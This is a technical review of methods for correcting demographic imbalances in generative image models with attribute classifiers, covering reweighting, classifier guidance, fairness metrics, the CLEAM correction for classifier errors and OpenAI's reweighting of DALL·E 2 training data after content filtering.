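# Correcting the biases of generative models with attribute classifiers: what works and what goes wrong

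## What a generator's default balances are and how a second network shifts them

A generative model, or generator, is a neural network that produces new images, text or sound resembling the examples in its training set. Training fits a probability distribution to those examples, and each output, called a sample, is a random draw from the fitted distribution. One sample from a face generator could show almost anyone, but over ten thousand samples the shares of women, men and people with glasses settle near fixed values. The uncorrected shares are the generator's *default distribution*, which many papers call the prior.

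Operators often need shares that differ from the generator's defaults. For example, synthetic faces used to audit a face recognition system should match the population the audit covers (Jiang, Austern and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*). The shares the operator asks for are the *target proportions*, and the gap between these and the default shares is the *skew*. One remedy is to add a second network, usually much smaller, that recognises the attribute. Its output determines which samples to favour, or in which direction to adjust a partly generated one.

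### Latent codes and diffusion

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns random numbers, called the *latent code*, into an image in one pass. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes its training as a game in which the generator produces synthetic data from random variables and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish that data from real data. After training, the generator is a fixed function, so the share of women in its output is the probability that it maps a random code to a woman's face. Drawing the codes differently changes that share without retraining the generator.

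A *diffusion model* is trained to estimate a clean image from a copy with added Gaussian noise of strength σ. The estimate minus the noisy image, divided by σ², is the *score*, the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps while σ falls. To find out when an image's content becomes fixed, Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, froze half-finished images, restarted generation twelve times from each, and counted what came out. Coarse distinctions (vehicle or animal) became fixed earlier than fine ones (which animal), at about twice the noise level. This suggests that a push towards an attribute can work only during part of the process, though Khilar's attempt to locate the best part on real images was inconclusive.

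### Why the training proportions come back

Generators are trained to match their data, including the proportions of different groups in it. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) trained BigGAN, a large GAN, on the celebrity photographs of the CelebA dataset. A classifier labelled 67% of the generated faces female and 33% male, in line with the skew of the photographs. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) varied the racial composition of the training set and found that the outputs preserved it. Truncation, which improves image quality by drawing latent codes only from near the centre of their range, made the imbalance worse.

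A diffusion model with a perfect score would reproduce the training distribution exactly, but real models miss slightly. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, has ten classes of equal size, so each class should make up 10% of the output. Khilar sampled EDM, a diffusion model from NVIDIA, and found that the typical class was off by about a tenth of its proper share with the standard sampler and by about 17% with a coarse 256-step sampler. Counting noise accounts for a little of both figures. An older model, DDPM, did much worse, producing 19% frogs and only about 6% each of dogs and ships.

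The same network can thus have several default distributions, depending on how one samples from it. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) prompted the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion for a portrait photo of a lawyer and varied only the number of sampling steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. In their experiments with smaller models, some settings made the skew smaller than in the training data and others made it larger.

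Whether generators exaggerate the imbalances in their training data or only copy them is less clear than some papers suggest. d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, write that diffusion models inherit imbalances and often exaggerate them. Roos and colleagues warn that "bias amplification" presupposes a baseline, and that many comparisons use real-world statistics, which don't measure the training set. They cite work by Seshadri and others, who found that most, but not all, of an apparent amplification of gender stereotypes disappeared after they adjusted for the difference between the long training captions and the short, neutral test prompts. The dispute matters less for correcting the output, because the share to correct is the one the generator actually produces. Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026), in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion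 Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, accordingly ignore the training shares and estimate the default from 10,000 generated faces.

### The attribute network

An *attribute network* takes a sample *x* and estimates the probability *p*(*y*|*x*) of each value *y* of an attribute. For example, it might give a face a 0.9 probability of being a woman's and 0.1 of being a man's. The simplest kind is an ordinary image classifier. Razafindralambo and colleagues trained theirs on 25,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA.

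Such a classifier has only seen clean images, which is a problem if it has to judge a half-finished one. Khilar instead trained a network on noisy images. It recognised 82% of test pictures at a noise level of σ = 0.25, 64% at σ = 1 and 34% at σ = 4. A third option is to use the generator's internal activations instead of the pixels, since they encode attributes rather well. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) attached a single linear layer to the narrowest part of the denoising network, and a few thousand labelled examples were enough to train it.

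### The weighting rule

Suppose the generator's pictures of women are fine as pictures of women, and likewise for men, and only the shares are wrong. The joint distribution of images and attribute values factors as *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*|*y*) *p*(*y*). The correction keeps the first factor, which describes what women and men look like in the output, and replaces the default shares *p*(*y*) by target shares *p*\*(*y*). Summing over *y* gives the new distribution of images, and Bayes' rule, *p*(*x*|*y*) = *p*(*y*|*x*) *p*(*x*) / *p*(*y*), rewrites it in terms of things one can measure:

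$$p^*(x) \;=\; \sum_y p(x\mid y)\,p^*(y) \;=\; p(x)\,\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

The fraction at the end is the *correction weight* of an attribute value, its target share divided by its default share. The sum is the weight of a particular image, which is the average of the correction weights under the attribute network's probabilities for that image. Razafindralambo and colleagues trace this rule to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it in 1957 as a way to revise beliefs. The rule gives the distribution closest to the original among all those that have the target shares. Ordinary conditioning, such as generating only women, is the special case in which one value has a target share of 1.

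If a generator produces 70% women and 30% men and the target is 50/50, the correction weight is 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714 for women and 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.667 for men.

| Score for "woman" | Calculation | Weight of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.714 + 0.1 × 1.667 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.714 + 0.5 × 1.667 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.714 + 0.9 × 1.667 | 1.57 |

A weight of 0.81 means the image should turn up 81 times for every 100 times it turns up now. If the scores are well calibrated, the weights average exactly 1 across all samples, so computing their average is a quick sanity check.

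The middle row is easy to get wrong because the rule requires the probability that an image shows a woman *given that this generator produced it*, while a classifier's scores also reflect the mix of its own training set. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of women and men gives a score of 0.5 to a face that carries no information about gender. But 70% of this generator's faces are women's, so the right probability for such a face is 0.7, and its weight is 0.7 × 0.714 + 0.3 × 1.667 = 1.00. This is correct, since an uninformative image should be weighted neither up nor down. Using the raw 0.5 gives 1.19, which is too high. Khilar's version of the correction includes this adjustment, with separate terms for the classifier's training shares, the generator's shares and the target.

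Reweighting also becomes less reliable when an attribute value is rare. With a default share of 2% and a target of 50%, each image with the rare value gets a weight of 25, so about 2% of the images carry half of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, a thousand weighted samples are worth about 840 unweighted ones from the 70/30 generator, but only about 78 from a 98/2 generator. If the generator never produces a value, the weight is undefined and reweighting cannot correct the imbalance.

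The rule preserves *p*(*x*|*y*), including every association within each group. In the CelebA-HQ generator of Razafindralambo and colleagues, about 95% of the women look young but only 48% of the men do. Balancing the genders perfectly therefore lowers the overall share of young faces from 82% to about 71%. This unintended shift occurs even when the attribute network makes no mistakes, because the correction fixes the balance of genders but not of ages.

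### From weights to gradients

A weight specifies how often an image should appear. To match the weights, one can discard or repeat finished samples, or change the sampling itself so that wanted images come up more often. For diffusion models, the second approach grew out of *classifier guidance*. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) turned classifier guidance into a practical tool, building on earlier work by Sohl-Dickstein and Song.

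Their aim was narrower than balance. They wanted images of one chosen class *y*. By Bayes' rule the noisy images of that class have probability proportional to *p*(*x*ₜ) *p*(*y*|*x*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the half-finished image at step *t*. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y) \;=\; \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \;+\; \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

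The diffusion model already supplies the first term. The second is the gradient of an attribute network with respect to the image, so it indicates how to alter the pixels to make the class more probable. In each step the unguided sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and guidance shifts the mean:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t),\; \Sigma\big)$$

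Here *p*_φ is a classifier trained on noisy images, and *s* is the *guidance strength*. In theory *s* should be 1, but in practice that was too weak. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, and the images did not look like that class. Dhariwal and Nichol had to raise *s* well above 1 before the probability approached 100%.

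Increasing *s* reduces the variety of the samples, because multiplying the gradient by *s* amounts to replacing *p*(*y*|*x*) with *p*(*y*|*x*) raised to the power *s*. An image that scores 0.9 is 1.5 times as favoured as one that scores 0.6 when *s* = 1, and about 58 times as favoured when *s* = 10, so samples concentrate around the images the classifier scores highest. For an unconditional ImageNet model at *s* = 10, precision (the fraction of generated images that fall within the range of real ones) rose from 0.61 to 0.76, while recall (the fraction of real images that fall within the range of generated ones) fell from 0.63 to 0.44. Recall measures variety, so this drop is a concern when the correction is meant to broaden the output.

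Classifier guidance on its own steers each image to a single class. Assigning half the samples to each class beforehand can produce a 50/50 split, as can replacing the classifier term with the logarithm of the weighted sum from the previous section.

### Where the network can act

The earliest point at which to correct the balance is in the training data. Choi and colleagues assumed a large skewed dataset and a small representative one, neither labeled for gender. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability *c* that an image came from the representative set. The ratio *c*/(1 − *c*), adjusted for the sizes of the datasets, estimates how much more common similar images are in the representative set, and it weights that image's contribution to the training loss. This is the same correction weight as before, but nobody has to specify the attribute. Compared with baselines of similar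 image quality, the method reduced bias by 49% on their more skewed split of CelebA and by 24% on the less skewed one. Its drawback is that it requires training the generator.

A classifier can sort many of a GAN's random starting codes by labeling the faces the GAN generates from them. One can then draw codes in the desired proportions.

Most recent work on diffusion models intervenes during the sampling steps. Parihar and colleagues adjust the internal activations of a whole batch. Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, treat generation as a trajectory and search for the smallest set of perturbations that brings the finished batch to its target. Khilar's experiment applies the weighting rule most directly, with a guidance strength that is fixed by theory and needs no tuning. Two rounds of correction lowered the class imbalance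 from 0.134 to 0.051 without changing image quality. The lower figure is about what random sampling would produce from a perfectly balanced generator. But both figures were measured with the same classifier that did the steering. Measurements with an independent classifier confirmed a much smaller improvement, from 0.119 to 0.074.

Fine-tuning changes the trained generator itself. Luan and colleagues describe two examples. Shen and others use a loss that compares the attribute shares of generated images with the target, and Miao and others use reinforcement learning with a reward for diversity. The correction adds no computation at sampling time, but each new target requires more training.

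The last method selects among finished samples. It requires no access to the generator's internals, so it works with commercial models behind a web interface. Jiang and colleagues query the model repeatedly, label each output and return a subset whose shares match the target. Because the method never alters an image, women in the selected set look exactly like women in the original output. Their exact algorithm first draws a random list of the attribute values to be delivered, then keeps querying until it can fill the list. The number of queries depends on the rarest value. Collecting 500 women and 500 men takes about 1,670 queries with a 70/30 generator and about 25,000 with a 98/2 generator. If the samples are only used to compute an average, one can keep them all and weight them instead, as *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (2019)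 proposes.

### Measuring balance and quality

The usual measure of balance is the *fairness discrepancy*, or FD, which Choi and colleagues introduced. Run a classifier over the generated samples, average its probabilities, and take the Euclidean distance to the target proportions:

$$\mathrm{FD} \;=\; \Big\lVert\, p^* - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x_i) \,\Big\rVert_2$$

Here *c*(*x*ᵢ) lists the classifier's probabilities for sample *i*. Choi and colleagues took the target from a reference dataset; later papers mostly write it down directly. The uncorrected CelebA-HQ generator of Razafindralambo and colleagues has a male share of 0.296, hence a female share of 0.704. Against a 50/50 target both shares are off by 0.204, and √(0.204² + 0.204²) = 0.288. For a two-valued attribute FD is thus 1.41 times the gap in either share, and with a balanced target it cannot exceed 0.707. (Some papers use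 the same letters for the Fréchet distance, which is something else.)

For image quality the field relies on the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID, from Heusel and colleagues. Both real and generated images pass through Inception, a network for recognising objects, which turns each one into a list of 2,048 features. One then fits a Gaussian to each cloud of features and computes the distance between the two Gaussians. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the closed form, with means μ and covariances Σ for the reference images *r* and the generated images *g*:

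$$\mathrm{FID} \;=\; \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

A lower FID is usually better, but FID compares populations of images and can miss changes in single pictures. When Lee and Kim gave Stable Diffusion more denoising steps, scores from a network that predicts human preferences improved, but FID got worse. Two thirds of the deterioration came from a drift towards simple scenes with one object, which were rare in the reference photographs. Conversely, Razafindralambo and colleagues steered a CIFAR-10 model with the same Inception features that FID uses, and cut its FID from 5.88 to 2.55 with hardly any visible change. Debiasing can also raise FID. If two thirds of the reference images show women, a generator that moves to 50/50 moves away from the reference proportions, so its FID may rise even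 though no single face looks worse.

A lower FD or FID is usually evidence of improvement only when both values come from the same test protocol. FD depends on the classifier and its errors. For the same uncorrected generator, Razafindralambo and colleagues list a male share of 0.296 in one experiment and 0.264 in another, where the classifier predicted gender and age jointly. The second figure would make the FD 0.334 instead of 0.288, a difference larger than some published improvements. FID depends on the reference set, and the CIFAR-10 model that scored 5.88 against the training images scored 9.76 against the smaller test set. FID is also too high for small samples, so Khilar compares only runs of equal size. Details of the code can change it too, so Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed their competitors' values wherever they could.

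## Measuring the balance with a classifier that makes mistakes

Fairness discrepancy is computed from a classifier's counts, so a skewed generator can get a perfect score of 0 if the classifier makes mistakes. Earlier papers assumed that this problem was minor if the classifier was accurate. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested that assumption in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* by having people label generated images and comparing their counts with the classifiers'.

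### Human counts and classifier counts

The test images were about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, both trained on CelebA-HQ, and about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion images were made with four prompts that don't mention gender. Four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each image for gender (and, for the GANs, for black hair), and the majority decided. Workers could mark a poor image as unidentifiable, which removed 3% of the GAN faces and 1% of the Stable Diffusion images. The four labels agreed on 97% of the GAN images and 99% of the Stable Diffusion images. By this count, StyleGAN2 produces 64.2% women and StyleSwin 65.6%.

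ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, correctly classified 94.7% of the women and 98.3% of the men in real validation photographs, an average of about 97%. It classified 61.0% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women, 3.2 percentage points below the true share of 64.2%. Teo and colleagues divide this gap by the true share to get an error of 4.98%. VGG-16, an older network, correctly classified 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men. It classified only 53.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces as women, which made a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced.

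Relative errors of this kind depend on which group is in the denominator. The same 3.2 points amount to 8.9% of the men's share. Comparing the error with the skew is more useful for judging a correction. StyleGAN2's FD is 0.201 by the human count and 0.156 by ResNet-18's count, so the classifier understates the skew by more than a fifth.

For Stable Diffusion the classifier was CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which correctly identified 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", CLIP classified 20.3% of the faces as women, while people counted 18.6%. The difference is only 1.7 percentage points, though the relative error is 9.14%. Changing the wording of the prompt shifted the share of women far more, from 22.6% for "one person" to 54.8% for "a person" by the human count.

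### The correction formula

Call the true share of one group *p*₀ and the share the classifier counts *p̂*₀. Let α₀ be the fraction of group 0 that the classifier labels correctly, and α₁ the same fraction for group 1. An image can end up in the count for group 0 in two ways. Either it belongs there and the classifier gets it right, which happens with probability *p*₀α₀, or it belongs to group 1 and the classifier gets it wrong, with probability (1 − *p*₀)(1 − α₁). Adding the two gives the expected count:

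$$\hat p_0 \;=\; p_0\,\alpha_0 \;+\; (1-p_0)(1-\alpha_1)$$

Solving for *p*₀ gives the correction that Teo and colleagues named CLEAM, for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement:

$$p_0 \;=\; \frac{\hat p_0-(1-\alpha_1)}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1}$$

For ResNet-18 on StyleGAN2, the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.930 = 0.638, which cuts the error from 4.98% to 0.62%. For VGG-16, the paper reports a corrected share of 0.636. The accuracies it prints give 0.626, but either figure is far closer to the truth than 0.532. Epidemiologists use the same algebra to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With more than two groups, the accuracies become a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to each group, and correcting the shares means solving a system of linear equations.

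The formula also explains why average accuracy is a poor guide. If a classifier is equally accurate on both groups, its mistakes cancel at a true 50/50 split and make any other split look more balanced than it is. At 88% accuracy on each group, the measured distance from 50% is only 0.76 times the true one. Teo and colleagues checked this with a pseudo-generator that draws real photographs in known proportions. A hair classifier with accuracies of 88.1% and 88.7% measured a true 50% as 50.0% and a true 90% as 80.3%. When accuracies differ between the groups, even a balanced set looks skewed. A classifier for "young", with accuracies of 74.9% and 85.2%, measured a true 50% as 45%. On StyleGAN2's hair colours, two classifiers that both averaged about 88% had relative errors of 6.84% and 11.98%, because the second was less accurate on the larger group.

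Taking more samples doesn't remove the bias caused by the classifier's mistakes. From 30 batches of 400 images, the uncorrected 95% confidence interval for StyleGAN2's share of women ran from 60.2% to 61.8%, which excludes the true 64.2%. Applying the formula to both ends of the interval gives 62.9% to 64.6%, which includes it. The corrected interval is slightly wider because of the division by α₀ + α₁ − 1. The widening is small for a good classifier, but if a classifier is right only 60% of the time on each group, the divisor is 0.2 and the interval becomes five times as wide.

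Calibrating the classifier's probabilities is not a substitute for CLEAM. On the attribute "attractive", temperature scaling, which rescales a classifier's confidence without changing its decisions, left the average error at 12.4%, while CLEAM reduced it to 2.0%. CLEAM uses hard decisions, whereas FD is often computed from average probabilities. The same derivation works for probabilities if α₀ is the average probability of group 0 that the classifier gives to true members of group 0, and α₁ is defined the same way for group 1.

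The correction's weak point is that it requires knowing the classifier's accuracies. Teo and colleagues measured them on real photographs, then checked them against the labelled GAN faces. For gender, the two sets agreed to within about two percentage points. That difference is small, but the confidence interval is calculated as if the accuracies were exact, and an error of one percentage point in α₀ changes StyleGAN2's corrected share by about 0.7 points.

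### Which earlier gains survive

Papers on fair generation had reported improvements smaller than 4.98%. Teo and colleagues calculated that Choi and colleagues' importance weighting had improved the measured share by 2.35% over its baseline. A method by Um and Suh then gained 0.75% over importance weighting, and an earlier method by Teo's group gained 0.32%. Teo and colleagues conclude that their findings "cast doubt" on such results.

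This is too strong for some of them. The 4.98% is the gap between a measured share and the true one, while a reported gain is the difference between two measured shares. If the same classifier measures generators A and B with the same accuracies, the constant part of the error drops out:

$$\hat p_0^{A}-\hat p_0^{B} \;=\; (\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1)\,(p_0^{A}-p_0^{B})$$

The factor in front is below 1, so classifier errors shrink the measured improvement but don't create one. The retest in the paper's appendix is consistent with this. With importance weighting, a BigGAN's share of women, corrected for classifier errors, fell from 73.8% to 69.0%, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The method did reduce the skew, although the generator was more skewed than the original measurement had suggested.

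The 0.32% gain is doubtful for a different reason. It corresponds to a drop in FD from 0.107 to 0.105, or a change in the share of 0.14 percentage points. Distinguishing that from sampling noise would take roughly a million images per generator. Even then, the cancellation requires equal accuracies on both generators' images, and a difference of about 0.3 points in α₀ would be enough to produce the whole gain. Teo and colleagues often found larger differences than that between sets of images. Nobody has shown that the 0.32% gain is false, but the measurements could not have established it.

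### How a measurement error becomes a target

The error does more harm when the operator optimises the measured share. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 75% of group 0 and 97% of group 1. The share it labels as group 0 is then 0.03 + 0.72 *p*₀, where *p*₀ is the true share.

| True share of group 0 | Share the classifier counts | Measured FD | True FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.359 | 0.283 |
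| 50% | 39.0% | 0.156 | 0 |
| 65.3% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.216 |

If an operator raises the guidance strength until the classifier labels half the samples as group 0, the generator will overshoot true balance and produce about 65% group 0, despite a perfect measured score.

The count can also reach 50% without any image changing group. Suppose group 0 is women, and the quarter of them that the classifier misses mostly have short hair. If the generator still produces 50% women but gives nearly all of them long hair, the classifier might recognise 97% of them, and its count would rise from 39% to 50%. Guidance can easily cause this, because lengthening a woman's hair raises the classifier's probability for group 0, just as turning a man into a woman does.

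CLEAM would not detect this. Using the old accuracy of 75%, it would convert the count of 50% women into an estimate of 65.3%, when the true share is 50%. The correction is valid only if α₀ and α₁ hold for the images being measured, so one has to measure both again on the steered output.

For the same reason, one classifier should not be used both to steer generation and to measure the result. Steering moves images to wherever the classifier's probability is high, including places where that probability is wrong, and the same classifier then counts those images as successes. In Khilar's CIFAR-10 experiment, the measured improvement shrank by nearly half when an independent classifier was used to measure it.

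A second classifier helps more when its mistakes differ from the first one's. Two networks trained on the same CelebA labels may well misclassify the same short-haired women. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses more varied models than most papers. It trains the generator with a reward from CLIP, and its evaluation adds FairFace, a widely used classifier of gender, race and age, and a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about the person shown. The CLIP reward has a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the groups) of 0.767, against 0.805 for FairFace. Agreement among these models is reassuring, but none of them is accurate enough to be treated as ground truth. A modest human count is often a better check, since 600 hand-labelled images are enough to estimate a share near 50% to within about four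 percentage points.

### Tests on generated faces in 2026

Classifiers learn mostly from real photographs, so their accuracy on generated faces has to be measured separately. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested FairFace before using it to audit eight text-to-image models. On a standard set of real portraits, it classified gender correctly 97% of the time and race 90%. They then generated faces with prompts that named a gender, race and age group, and compared FairFace's labels with the prompts. Its gender label matched the prompt at least 97% of the time under each of six emotion prompts, and when it got the age group wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring one.

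These results are encouraging, but the test is probably easier than the real task. A prompt that asks for a young Asian woman tends to produce a clear example, whereas the audit used prompts that named no group, which leaves more room for ambiguous faces. Small errors also matter more when a group is rare. Wei and colleagues found that young Black women made up only 1.3% of the faces on average. If a group's true share is 1% and the classifier wrongly assigns 1% of everyone else to it, the measured share is about 2%, and the correction weight is half what it should be.

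*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) relies on a much smaller check. DeepFace, an open-source face analysis tool, labelled 8,100 generated images of people in various occupations, and one author compared its gender labels with their own on 50 of them. They agreed on 48. The main finding, that 76.4% of the images show men, holds despite the small check. For a balanced set to give that figure, DeepFace would have to recognise, for example, all of the men and only 47% of the women, and then about 13 of the 50 labels should have been wrong, not two. But if 76.4% of the 50 images show men, only about a dozen show women, too few to estimate DeepFace's accuracy on women, which CLEAM needs. That accuracy matters for the 16 of 80 combinations of model and occupation that are within 9.8 points of an even split. The paper describes these results as only indicative, but the 9.8-point margin accounts for sampling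 noise, not DeepFace's errors.

Few of these papers correct their counts, but d'Audiffret and colleagues do so for gender and eyeglasses on CelebA and CelebA-HQ. Their CelebA-HQ gender classifier recognises 98.9% of women and 96.8% of men, so without the correction a perfectly balanced set would have a measured FD of 0.015, more than the 0.008 they report for their best setting. They don't correct race because CelebA-HQ has no race labels for measuring the accuracies, and they don't correct their Stable Diffusion results either. They also apply the correction only after sampling, so they still steer towards the uncorrected share. They suggest moving the correction into the sampling loop as future work. In the example with 75% and 97%, that would mean aiming for a count of 39% and checking during sampling that the accuracies haven't changed.

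### What the categories leave out

A corrected count still uses the classifier's categories. FairFace sorts every face into male or female, so Wei and colleagues describe their results as shares of male-coded and female-coded faces, meaning how the image presents gender, not how anyone identifies. *Multi-Axis Max@K* notes that binary labels exclude non-binary identities. The exclusion can also affect the generated images. Faces that are hard to classify lower the classifier's accuracy, so a generator that stops producing androgynous faces becomes easier to measure, and FD does not measure this loss.

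The boundaries between racial groups are unstable. Wei and colleagues began with five groups and found that FairFace did clearly worse on Indian and Latino faces. They settled on White, Black, Asian and Others, and put Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces in "Others". Nineteen human raters identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused the other three groups with one another. A better classifier may therefore not solve the problem. CLEAM would not either, because it needs reliable labels to measure the classifier's accuracies, and it divides by a number that approaches zero as two groups become indistinguishable. Merging the groups makes the count more reliable, but no correction can then address imbalances among the groups inside "Others".

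For Stable Diffusion, d'Audiffret and colleagues follow an existing protocol with a different set of four races (White, Black, Asian and Indian), each with a target of 25%. They take FairFace's probabilities for these four without rescaling them to add up to 1. If the remaining probability belongs to Latino and Middle Eastern faces, as FairFace's other categories suggest, a generator can get a perfect score only if it produces no such faces.

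Pooled counts also don't show which people appear together. If half the pictures of "a group of nurses" showed only women and half only men, FD would be 0. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found a similar problem in a method that applied one correction to the whole scene. The method improved the overall balance but made the people within each picture more alike than in the uncorrected output.

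## Reweighting training data after a filter removed too many women: DALL·E 2

A classifier used to select a generator's training images can change what the generator produces. This happened with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's text-to-image model of 2022. In a post that year on the model's training data, OpenAI described how its filters made a skew toward men worse and how it used another classifier to correct most of this effect.

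The training data were hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI wanted to remove graphic violence and sexual content before training, so it built a classifier for each category, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples. To reduce false alarms, it had people label images that the current classifier flagged. To find images the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different splits of the labelled data, identified the violent or sexual images that these versions often missed, and had people label similar images from the main collection.

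OpenAI set the filters' final thresholds to catch nearly everything they targeted, even though this produced many false positives. It reasoned that teaching a model more later is much easier than making it forget something. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

### What happened to "a ceo"

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", for which the unfiltered model drew a smaller majority of men.

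OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing word frequencies in the image captions before and after filtering. The filters classify only images, but every image has a caption, so the comparison gives a rough idea of what the filters removed. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

This is a fairly small shift. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by 8.5%, which would turn an even split into 47.8% women and 52.2% men. If 80% of the CEO photos originally showed men, the same losses would raise that share to only 81.4%. To raise it to 95%, the filters would have had to remove about 80% of the photos of female CEOs, which seems unlikely for business portraits.

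Strong guidance towards the prompt probably also contributed. Text-to-image models like GLIDE usually sample with it, which reduces variety and may have turned a clear majority into a near-total one. OpenAI also gave no counts for either model, so a small sample may have made the change look larger than it was.

### Skewed data or skewed classifiers

OpenAI offered two explanations for why the filter removed too many images of women. The dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, so even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. Alternatively, the classifiers may be biased and flag harmless images of women too often.

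There is some evidence for both. On the data side, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. On the classifier side, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three publicly available "not safe for work" image detectors on photographs that it treated as harmless. The photographs came from GCC, a collection scraped from the web, and MSCOCO, a standard research dataset. The table gives the share of photographs that each detector wrongly flagged.

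| Detector | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN (ordinary image network) | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier (small network on CLIP features) | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance (Stable Diffusion's safety checker) | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Filtering the GCC photographs with the CLIP-classifier would reduce the share showing women from 36.3% to 31.9%. Many of the flagged women were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. In one photograph, the classifier reacted mainly to a woman's face, although the man beside her showed much more skin.

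Part of the gap could come from the data, because some of the GCC images may be suggestive enough that flagging them is not clearly a mistake. The audit also didn't include OpenAI's in-house classifiers. Its results make classifier bias in DALL·E 2's filters plausible, but they don't establish it.

Reweighting can restore the overall balance whether the data or the classifiers caused the imbalance. If the data caused it, each removal may be correct, and only the balance needs fixing. But if the classifiers caused it, the filter is also discarding harmless photographs, which better classifiers would keep and reweighting can't recover.

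### Turning a classifier's odds into training weights

OpenAI explained the reweighting with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset contains 50 photos of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. A generator trained on the remaining 25 cats and, on average, 12.5 dogs would draw cats two thirds of the time. Multiplying the training loss of every dog photo by 2 restores the balance, because it has the same effect as including each dog photo twice.

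In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which categories a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, giving it equally many images from each. By Bayes' rule, the odds from an ideal classifier equal the ratio of the two densities:

$$w(x) \;=\; \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)} \;=\; \frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}$$

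If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being from the unfiltered dataset, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images like this one are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so the image gets a training weight of 4.

A classifier that recognises only the species would produce these weights for the cats and dogs:

| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | Probability of "unfiltered" | Weight | Weighted share |
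|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Dogs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

Dogs again count twice as much as cats. These are correction weights, with the unfiltered shares as the target.

OpenAI took the approach from Choi and colleagues, who reweighted training data to match a small representative dataset. Choi and colleagues recommend checking on held-out images that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, because the weights are odds, and converting probabilities to odds magnifies errors. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the weight rises from 4 to 9.

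In the hardest test with a single attribute, 90% of the faces in the large dataset were women's. After reweighting, a gender classifier labelled 52 of a sample of 100 generated faces as women and 48 as men. Training on the representative dataset alone produced no recognisable faces. Labelling each image with the dataset it came from did not have the intended effect, probably because that label is too weak a clue to the difference in gender balance. On average, reweighting reduced bias by 25%.

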